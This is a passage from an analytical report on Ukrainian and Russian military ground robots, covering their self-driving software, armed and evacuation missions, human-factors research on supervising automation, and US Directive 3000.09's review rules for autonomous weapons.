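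Andrii Kopach, who commands Lava's ground robot battalion, said the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher", and wants one dispatcher to handle several robots at once. He also said the mission had proved such systems ready for real combat, but proving that would take dozens of drives without a failure, and this mission was a single drive. Lava helped write the requirements for the software, which Apex AI is developing, so the regiment isn't a neutral judge of it.

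In the other mission, in late August 2026, soldiers of the 429th Achilles Brigade used TerMIT robots with a navigation unit called AI KIT on a 17-hour route. The manufacturer, TENCORE, supplied the details for Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), which doesn't say how far the robots went or how much of the way a person steered. TENCORE called it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports that the company had said only "maybe" in an interview published three weeks earlier.

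AI KIT works without a scan of the route. Off-road, it looks for a way through or for the tracks of other vehicles, assesses whether the robot can pass, and follows preset rules if the robot can't. It only needs to assess whether an obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a wrecked car, is too big to get past, not identify it. At night it uses a thermal camera.

As of December 2026, TENCORE was still working on robots that can keep going with no operator, radio link or satellite positioning. The company said that most of the missions customers had asked about required this ability.

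### Why units want self-driving robots and why few have them

Lava's statement gives the main reasons for automating the driving. Steering a robot takes many hours of concentration, and one mistake can end the mission. Software that can follow the road also makes the robot less dependent on a constant link. If the signal drops in the open, a hand-steered robot stops and becomes an easy target, while a self-driving one can keep going. But the operator loses the video too, so they can't watch for mines until the signal returns.

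Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Front-line units often have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have as few as 30%, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Robot units have to recruit operators from the same shrinking army, and Small Wars Journal notes that training them is harder than it looks. Mykola Zinkevych, who leads an armed robot unit called NC13, has recruited soldiers who had previously gone absent without leave, and said in dev.ua's *50% of our unit’s fighters are former SZChshnyky* that they make up half of his unit.

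Self-driving equipment adds to the price of a robot that may not last long. A hypothetical $15,000 robot that survives ten trips costs $1,500 a trip. If sensors and a computer add $5,000, it has to survive 13 or 14 trips to keep that cost the same. It might do so if most robots are lost in ditches or to broken control links, but better steering won't help them last much longer if most are lost to drones.

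RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that navigating battlefield terrain takes a great deal of computing power. Putting the computer on board adds to the robot's cost and complexity, while leaving it at base makes the robot depend on the radio link again.

Buyers are selective about what they want automated. TerMIT robots can already unload their cargo automatically at the end of a route, but no one has asked TENCORE for a robot that would do this on its own when communications are down. Perhaps soldiers at the position can unload it themselves, or perhaps buyers don't want ammunition dropped where no one can check who is waiting for it.

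The Defence Ministry isn't aiming for full autonomy everywhere. It opened an AI centre in March 2026, and the centre's head, Danylo Tsvyok, gave LB.ua an interview that June titled *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026).

### Guns and explosives

Armed missions are a small share of the total but get most of the headlines, and many are described as firsts. The Lowy Institute dates Ukraine's first documented all-robot assault to December 2024. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots and drones with no Ukrainian infantry involved, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*. Even so, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that President Zelenskyy presented a later operation, which used seven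 types of robot, as the first capture of a position by machines alone.

The longest of these missions took place in 2025 and required hardly any movement. Soldiers of the 3rd Assault Brigade held a position for 45 days with a single robot carrying a machine gun, Zinkevych told Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. Even a stationary robot was useful because the Ukrainians often had no spare soldiers to man the gun, unlike the US Army when it parked its SWORDS robots behind sandbags in Iraq. The robot still needed batteries and ammunition, and an army spokesperson quoted in Small Wars Journal said there is never enough of either.

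Many armed robots carry no gun and instead blow up at the target. NC13 says that in nine months it used robots in more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and over 400 strikes. It also claims to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych explained that this is the number of people robots replaced on strike missions, not the number who would have died. He said he would send two explosive robots to destroy a dugout, a job that might otherwise take up to eight soldiers. Even counting every operation, mission and strike separately, at eight soldiers each, the total would be only about 4,500.

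The largest reported attack failed. On 6 November 2026, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relayed accounts from Russian Telegram channels of an assault by 28 robots of Ukraine's Third Army Corps:

| Number | Weapon |
|---|---|
| 18 | Two AT4 anti-tank launchers each |
| 8 | Explosives, for driving into the target |
| 2 | An Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher |

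Russian sources said their side stopped the robots with explosive drones and bombs dropped from the air, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. Those sources had reason to exaggerate, but a Ukrainian outlet accepted the result. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, conceded that "the Russian drones won this time" but wrote that the next 28 robots might get through. Lenta.ru's *Российские военные дали бой взводу украинских роботов* (2026) reported that Russia's Defence Ministry had already announced the destruction of a platoon of Ukrainian robots in June.

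No Ukrainian infantry died in the November assault because none took part. At Ostapchuk's highest price, 28 robots cost $1.1 million without weapons, less than half the price of one of the American combat vehicles cancelled in 2025. But infantry usually have to hold the ground after an assault, and the robots don't make that easier if they never arrive.

People steered those robots by remote control. Humans also still make all attack decisions, according to a report by CSIS, a Washington research institute, cited by The Decoder. Some software helps with aiming. In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed a ground robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of the Black Sea coast. Bidochko describes the robot's machine gun as having AI-assisted targeting. That can mean that software outlines a possible target on the screen or keeps the gun on it as the robot moves. In either case, a person would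 still decide when to fire.

Explosive robots are harder to classify, because sending one toward a dugout is already most of the attack. 24 Канал describes a tactic called Griffin, in which large drones drop ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then begin an "autonomous" advance to their targets. If they drive without a link to an operator, a person makes the last decision before the drive begins, as with the PackBot's automatic return, but the consequences of an error would be much worse. However, the outlet doesn't explain how the robots navigate, and journalists often use "autonomous" for anything without a person on board.

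### Russian robots

Russia tried an armed ground robot in combat before Ukraine did. In 2018 it tested the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, in Syria. A researcher from a Russian Defence Ministry institute later told a conference that operators had repeatedly lost control of it, twice for as long as an hour and a half. The radio reached only a few hundred metres among buildings, and the gun was useless while the vehicle was moving. Like any remote-controlled robot, the Uran-9 needed a dependable link, and it was also large and expensive to lose.

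In Ukraine the Russians have relied on smaller machines. The best known, the Kurier, is a tracked platform that can carry cargo or weapons. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025) describes one armed with an automatic grenade launcher that the Russians had moved as close as they could to Ukrainian positions near Pokrovsk. A drone crew on patrol spotted it, and Ukrainian drones destroyed it.

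Russian losses are known only from Ukrainian counts, which disagree. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) puts the General Staff's total for the whole war at only 3,213 on 23 November. The 4,000 figure may include robots that were hit but later recovered by the Russians. The General Staff added ground robots to its list of Russian losses in May 2026, starting at 1,306 (Euromaidan Press, *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*). By its count, Ukraine destroyed roughly ten a day over the next six months. That rate suggests that Russia uses ground robots widely and that slow robots on either side are vulnerable to drones.

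### Sending a wounded comrade by robot

Ukrainian crews are willing to evacuate wounded comrades by robot. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now evacuate all its wounded and dead from the battlefield. Menichuk, a medic who commands a treatment point, told Kyiv Post that robots with stretchers can save her soldiers' lives by reopening routes that drones had closed. Robots are smaller than cars or armoured carriers and raise less dust.

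Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours to fetch a casualty, on a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. A drone hit the robot, and the operator briefly lost contact with it. Bidochko reports that the wounded soldier survived. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian drones and artillery attacking such missions.

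Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. According to Bidochko, the Russians destroyed six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre trip. *Robot rescue*, an article in the British Army magazine *Soldier*, is probably about the same man. In its account, he had a shattered foot and lived on food and water dropped by drones, a mine blew a wheel off the robot on its way to him, and the rescue took six hours. If both accounts are right, a robot missing a wheel averaged more than ten kilometres an hour, so at least one of the figures may be wrong.

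Six lost robots would have cost at most $240,000. The alternatives to using robots were to send people past the same drones or leave the man there. The crew could keep trying without much confidence in any one robot, just as bomb disposal teams used robots they complained about.

The choice is harder when comrades could carry the casualty. In an invented example, four soldiers carry a fifth, and each of the five has a 5% chance of being killed on the way, so an average of 0.25 people die. If the casualty instead rides alone on a robot and has a 15% chance of being killed, the average is 0.15. Using the robot saves lives on average but triples the wounded soldier's own risk. The commander's and the casualty's interests agree only when being carried is about as dangerous for the casualty as riding the robot, as was often the case near the front in 2026.

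In all these rescues, trust in the robot mostly meant trust in its tracks, its battery, its link and the person steering. The crews' readiness to put the wounded on hand-steered robots therefore shouldn't count as trust in self-driving software. Lava used that software for supplies first, which is sensible because a stranded crate of water can wait for another robot. Kopach expects evacuation to be the next stage, and 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* reports that the regiment plans to extend the software to combat tasks too.

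Crews mostly praise their robots for delivering supplies. The title of the Euromaidan Press article compares the robots to a food delivery service with the phrase "Glovo on maxxed-out settings". Artas, who commands a robot platoon in the 42nd Brigade, remembered a position that nobody had been able to supply for ten days until his soldiers got 200 kilograms through. The company is building a robot to recover other robots that have been hit or stuck, a job that bomb disposal crews in Iraq sometimes had to do on foot.

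Evidence that Ukrainian crews feel affection for their robots is harder to find. DW's reporter watched a robot nicknamed "Dream" leave at midnight, and the article's next heading is "'Dream' is shattered". A nickname is weak evidence of fondness, as it was among the crews Carpenter interviewed. Those crews could spend months with one Talon, while Ukrainian crews who lose several robots on a single rescue have much less time to get to know one or learn its particular faults.

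An instructor with the call sign Naruto, who teaches at a Ukrainian school for ground robot operators, told UNITED24 Media that the robots "can't replace a soldier" but can make a soldier's work easier and improve supply.

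## How human oversight changes as functions are added

Andrii Kopach, the Ukrainian battalion commander, wanted each operator to become a dispatcher who looks after several robots. This is a common way to use the attention that automation frees, and *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) already described this trend. The operator could instead watch the same robot more closely. Whether a new function improves oversight depends a lot on which use the army chooses.

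### How many robots one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. While one robot works alone the operator can attend to others, so:

robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

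If each robot needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time), the operator can attend to two others in that minute and so handle three in all. If better software extends the neglect time to 300 seconds, the number rises to 11. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time of zero, so by the same calculation an operator can handle only one.

A robot can gain several small functions without changing how many people a unit needs. Heading hold might let an operator look away for five seconds, which is too short to run a second robot. But once the added functions let each robot work alone for as long as another needs attention, one person can run two, and a commander who is short of soldiers will probably want that.

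Interaction time is hard to measure directly because it includes time the operator spends thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how many robots a person can operate at once and how long each stays active after an instruction, then calculate the interaction time from those.

The simple formula leaves out the time an operator needs to work out where a robot is and what it was doing. Sarah, one of the bomb disposal technicians Carpenter interviewed, had to do this after a break of only two or three seconds. If it takes 20 seconds each time the operator switches robots, the operator can handle far fewer of them.

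| Time the robot works alone | Robots per operator, 30 seconds of attention | Robots per operator, with 20 seconds more to regain the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 1.6 |
| 60 seconds | 3 | 2.2 |
| 300 seconds | 11 | 7 |

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. If the 300 seconds alone and the 30 seconds of attention are averages, and the actual times vary randomly (exponentially distributed), an operator with 11 robots would have two or more needing attention about 66% of the time. On average, 1.8 robots would be waiting. On the Ukrainian front, a waiting robot may be in the open, exposed to Russian drones.

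Failures can also share a cause. If a jammer stops all 11 robots at once and then switches off, the operator needs five minutes to get to the last one. The formula also omits failures that nobody notices, such as when a robot drives steadily in the wrong direction and appears to need no attention.

On the Lava regiment's mapped drive, the operator steered for only 1.4 of 20 kilometres but still had to supervise the other 18.6. At a constant speed, the steering time alone would allow 14 robots per operator. That figure is too high for planning because it leaves out the supervision and the crew needed to look after the robots.

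### Watching instead of driving

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the work that automation leaves to people, mainly in industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. These usually involve watching for trouble and taking over when it comes.

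Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed both to monitor an automated process and to take over from it. Even a highly motivated person can't closely watch a display where hardly anything happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the situation is likely to be harder than usual because something has already gone wrong.

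Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first generation to supervise an automated plant relies on skills learned by running it manually, which the next generation won't have. Ground robot operators are probably still in that first generation. Those who have driven thousands of kilometres by camera will recognise a slope that would tip a robot over, but a recruit who has mostly directed robots by clicking on a map may not. The recruit will also take the controls mainly in places the software couldn't handle, such as rubble and ditches.

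Manual skill may last better than Bainbridge feared. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If robot operators are similar, they will still be able to steer with a joystick after months of automatic driving but may lose track of where the robot is.

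### When the automation fails

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested the general pattern in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better at routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. But people using more automation knew less about what was going on, and they performed worse when it failed.

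The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, the second and third of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had distinguished. For a bomb disposal robot, the risky step would be going from outlining the wires on the screen to recommending which one to pull. Either feature could arrive as a modest software update, and the recommendation might look like the smaller change because it only adds an arrow to a picture that already has outlines.

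Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, often with participants who had learned the task that day. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control room simulator and didn't find it. They argued that the laboratory result may not apply to complex work. Onnasch and three colleagues replied that the nuclear study used an unsuitable kind of automation, didn't measure routine performance, and may have been too small to detect the effect. Neither side had tested ground robot crews, who are professionally trained like the nuclear operators but work with much less reliable machines.

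*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports two experiments in which people handled objects with a remote robot, a task closer to bomb disposal. Participants either made the large movements while software made the precise ones, or let software make both and had to notice and correct its errors. When the software was reliable, participants performed better with the more automated arrangement, found it less work and preferred it, but were less engaged. When the researchers introduced errors, their type and frequency clearly affected performance and workload but only partly affected how much people used the automation. Some participants may have kept using automation that made the task harder, much as Desai's busiest drivers stayed in a mode they had little trust in.

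### Fewer failures, and more of them missed

Even when a robot becomes much more reliable, its operator can miss slightly more failures per shift, as an example with invented numbers shows. An operator who drives by hand completes one run per shift. One run in ten goes wrong, but the operator is watching closely and misses only 5% of these failures. After years of upgrades, one run in 1,000 goes wrong, but the operator now supervises ten runs per shift and misses 60% of the failures.

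| | Driving by hand | After the upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per run | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Share of failures missed | 5% | 60% |
| Missed failures per run | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| Runs per operator per shift | 1 | 10 |
| Missed failures per operator per shift | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The chance of a missed failure on each run has fallen by a factor of more than eight, but the number of missed failures per operator has risen by a fifth. An army should care more about the total. If it needs only ten runs a shift, it can replace ten operators with one, and the expected number of missed failures falls from 0.05 to 0.006. If it keeps all ten operators and sends out 100 robots instead of ten, the expected number rises to 0.06, but the army gets ten times as many deliveries.

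Most of the danger in this example comes from the number of robots each person supervises. With the upgraded software and one run per shift, the operator would miss 0.0006 failures per shift, even if they still missed 60% of the failures that occurred. The upgrade's benefit would disappear at a little over eight runs per shift. The people who decide how many robots each operator supervises are usually not the engineers who wrote the software, and they may decide long after the last safety test.

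Operators also lose most of their practice at catching failures. An operator catches about one every 11 shifts under manual control and about one every 250 after the upgrades. Almost all of their runs then succeed, so they learn little about what a failure looks like or how many they have missed.

The example counts all failures equally. Real crews wouldn't, because overlooking a misidentified shell can kill someone, while overlooking a stuck supply robot causes an hour's delay. Failures that remain after years of upgrades may also be harder to see, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

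### Relieving an overloaded driver

Operators who drive a robot by hand are often too busy to watch its surroundings well. At the World Trade Center, robot operators spent over half their time working out the state of their machine. An operator who is keeping a robot out of a ditch may miss a wire beside the road. Software that avoids the ditch can leave the operator more attention for spotting the wire.

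Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested this in a simulated reconnaissance mission with unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. Participants identified targets in pictures from the aircraft, planned routes for the ground vehicles, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. One group did everything themselves. A second group had software that always identified the targets for them. For a third group, the software took over target identification only when a participant began to miss changes on the map.

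People with either kind of automation noticed more changes, knew more about the situation, and reported less workload than those without. The software that stepped in only when needed had the greater effect on noticing changes and on workload. Automating one task therefore helped people do another better, which is what a commander would hope for from automatic driving. However, this was a simulation with a demanding set of tasks, so people had good uses for their spare attention, and they were not given more vehicles when their performance improved.

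The infantry soldiers who wanted hands-on control of the SMET carrier had no attention to spare. If they had trusted and used a following function, they could have looked for the enemy instead of watching for rocks. Automation can therefore improve oversight most where remote control is already poor, provided the army lets operators keep some of the time saved.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

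Letting people experience automation failures in training helps somewhat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't. They still didn't check everything they should have, and the researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but doesn't eliminate it.

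Telling operators how confident the machine is can also help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors make simulated landing approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to try a different response when their first wasn't working. The updated estimate helped them judge when to trust the aid, just as a robot's operator might learn to trust automatic return on roads but not in rubble.

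Explaining the software's reasoning to people has had mixed results. Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked 30 people to choose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles while software recommended one. Participants made better choices when the software displayed its reasoning, and better still when it displayed its uncertainty as well. Their workload and response time did not increase. But in Wright's Army experiment, showing the reasoning did little to restore trust after the robot made an error. Unlike Mercado's participants, who could use the explanation to choose a plan, Wright's only watched.

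A robot can also ask for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot taking objects off shelves. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked the person to operate the arm. The person could also interrupt an attempt that looked likely to fail. The person and robot were scored as a team.

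| What happened | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot tried and succeeded | 3 |
| The robot asked for help | 1 |
| The person interrupted | 0 |
| The robot tried and failed | −4 |

If a successful attempt earns 3 points, a failed one loses 4, and the robot's chance of success is *p*, then letting it try is worth 7*p* − 4 points on average. Interrupting is better only when *p* is below about 57%, but asking for help is better whenever *p* is below about 71%. Between 57% and 71%, a good supervisor would let the robot try, though the team would do better if the robot asked for help. This calculation leaves out how asking affects trust, which was the main subject of the research. People intervened more when their trust was low, and a request for help with a difficult object could raise trust. A robot that took trust into account when deciding whether to ask performed better than one that ignored it.

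Requests for help from the robot ease Bainbridge's vigilance problem, since the operator no longer has to spot every difficulty while watching a screen where little happens. But the software can only request help with difficulties it detects. Requests would help with Langhout's puddle, whose depth the sensors can't measure, but not with a shell that the software has classified as a rock with high confidence. An operator who gets used to waiting for requests may be even less likely to look for mistakes like that.

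Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, adjust a robot's autonomy to the person's trust. They define autonomy as how likely the robot is to follow its own plan over a conflicting instruction. The robot estimates trust from the commands it has received and their timing. In a simulated earthquake rescue, a team using this method performed better than one with robots that did not adjust to trust, and people found the robots more acceptable.

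Giving a military robot more autonomy simply because its operator trusts it more could be dangerous. Operators who trust a robot too much are the least likely to check it, and they would be giving it more freedom to overrule them. Adjusting autonomy to the operator's workload or the difficulty of the ground seems safer.

Webb and Hunt propose settling much of this before the mission. The team would agree which tasks the robot may do by itself, which need supervision and which a person must do by remote control, and when to switch between them. For instance, if a robot watching a building came across a civilian who needed help, it would pass the decision to a person. They also note that a team short of trust doesn't have to repair it immediately, because giving the human more control reduces how much trust the team needs. They haven't tested the framework as a whole, but it would get crews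 to discuss a function like retro-traverse before they switched it on.

### Testing again after each change

After a software update, some of what operators learned about the robot from its displays and their training may be wrong, and so may the results of earlier safety tests. A change in one function can affect others because they share the same motors and the operator may use them in any combination. Six functions that can each be on or off give 64 combinations, and adding a seventh doubles that to 128.

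Repeating the tests thoroughly takes many runs when failures are rare. To be 95% sure that a robot fails on no more than one run in 1,000, testers would have to see 2,995 runs without a failure. No programme could do that many on a test range for each monthly update. Ukrainian robots went on about 800 missions a day in August 2026, so a fleet of that size could collect the runs within a week if every robot had the same software and somebody recorded the failures, but the crews would be testing the software in combat.

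Testers can reduce the burden by repeating only the tests that a change could affect, but they may misjudge which ones those are. There appear to be no published results on how many faults such retesting has caught in military ground robots, so it has less direct evidence than practice with failures or displays of confidence.

### Directive 3000.09 and small upgrades

American policy requires new tests when the military changes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, the military must test any further change well enough to ensure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. A new mode of behaviour needs its own tests. If a change alters how the system moves between modes, the Pentagon's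 test office may order operational tests of the whole system again.

The directive also requires a separate review by senior officials for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further operator input once switched on. Unless an exception applies, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this approval.

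How well the robot drives makes no difference to this classification. Suppose that the Army keeps improving an armed, remote-controlled robot.

| Upgrade | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drives itself along a route | No |
| Outlines possible targets on the screen | No |
| Ranks the targets and recommends one | No |
| Keeps the gun on the target the operator picked and chooses when to fire | No |
| Fires at any target of a certain type without the operator picking it | Yes, unless an exception applies |

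A series of small upgrades can take a robot through the first four rows without senior review. Upgrades that reach the last row officially require it, because the directive expressly covers modifications that turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one. By the fourth row, though, the operator may be doing little more than approving recommendations, and the robot has passed the point at which Onnasch and colleagues found that automation is most likely to hurt performance when it fails. The legal category doesn't depend on how often the operator rejects a recommendation.

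One exception covers weapons that defend remotely operated or autonomous vehicles. These weapons need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. A supply robot with a gun that automatically shoots down attacking drones could qualify. Letting the same gun fire automatically at soldiers would require a review, even if the software change were very small.

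The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, and a two-ton truck doesn't count as a weapon just because it could run over a soldier. Upgrades to a PackBot's automatic return or a supply truck's self-driving can therefore never trigger the directive's review, however many there are. Ordinary safety and acquisition rules still apply.

A modified version of an autonomous weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive doesn't define how much is substantial, but it rightly compares the new version with the approved weapon rather than with the last update. If seven updates each extended the area in which a weapon may search for targets by 10%, the last version would cover almost twice the approved area. Someone still has to track the cumulative change. A working group of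 Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service developing it asks.

Whether a weapon needs senior review can also depend on how the military intends to use it. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if the military does not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. In July 2026 the legal forum Just Security pointed out that some weapons in service can operate fully autonomously and are used as semi-autonomous weapons only because of doctrine and policy. A change of policy could make such a weapon autonomous without any new software. The directive tells commanders to obtain approval before they use a weapon autonomously in this way, so the safeguard works only if they recognise the change and report it.

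The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver and report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The primer explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon, and that a person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand.

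The 2023 revision made the rules easier to follow without changing them much. Breaking Defense reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for programme managers and the new working group, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons.

### Changes ordered in 2026

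On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A newer text may therefore have replaced the 2023 rules. Annual review would suit robots that change through software updates, but only if reviewers also examine how weapons already in service have changed.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, even if it isn't part of those weapons. Without this change, successive updates could move target selection from the robot to a command system, and the robot itself might never appear to become more autonomous. An operator who has to approve targets from dozens of robots and drones would also have much less time for each target.

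*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and switch to manual control. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets. The test office would have to check that a weapon works as expected, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

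The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the record covered armed ground robots and listed each robot's software version, researchers could see whether failures fell after an update and whether operators caught a smaller share of those that remained. They would still need to know how many runs each operator supervised, because an operator who supervises more runs can miss more failures even if there are fewer per run. The record might not cover unarmed robots, which have received most of the self-driving functions so far.

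No published study seems to have followed the same ground robot operators through successive upgrades. In the longest comparable experiment, six people interacted with one robot over three weeks, and the Army Reserve's survey of SMET units covered use of the vehicle at only one point in time. Most of the evidence for a gradual loss of attention or skill therefore comes from comparing different people with different amounts of automation. An army could measure changes in the same operators by choosing one company due to receive an upgrade, planting a few harmless failures in training runs before the upgrade, soon afterwards and six months later, and counting how many the operators caught each time.
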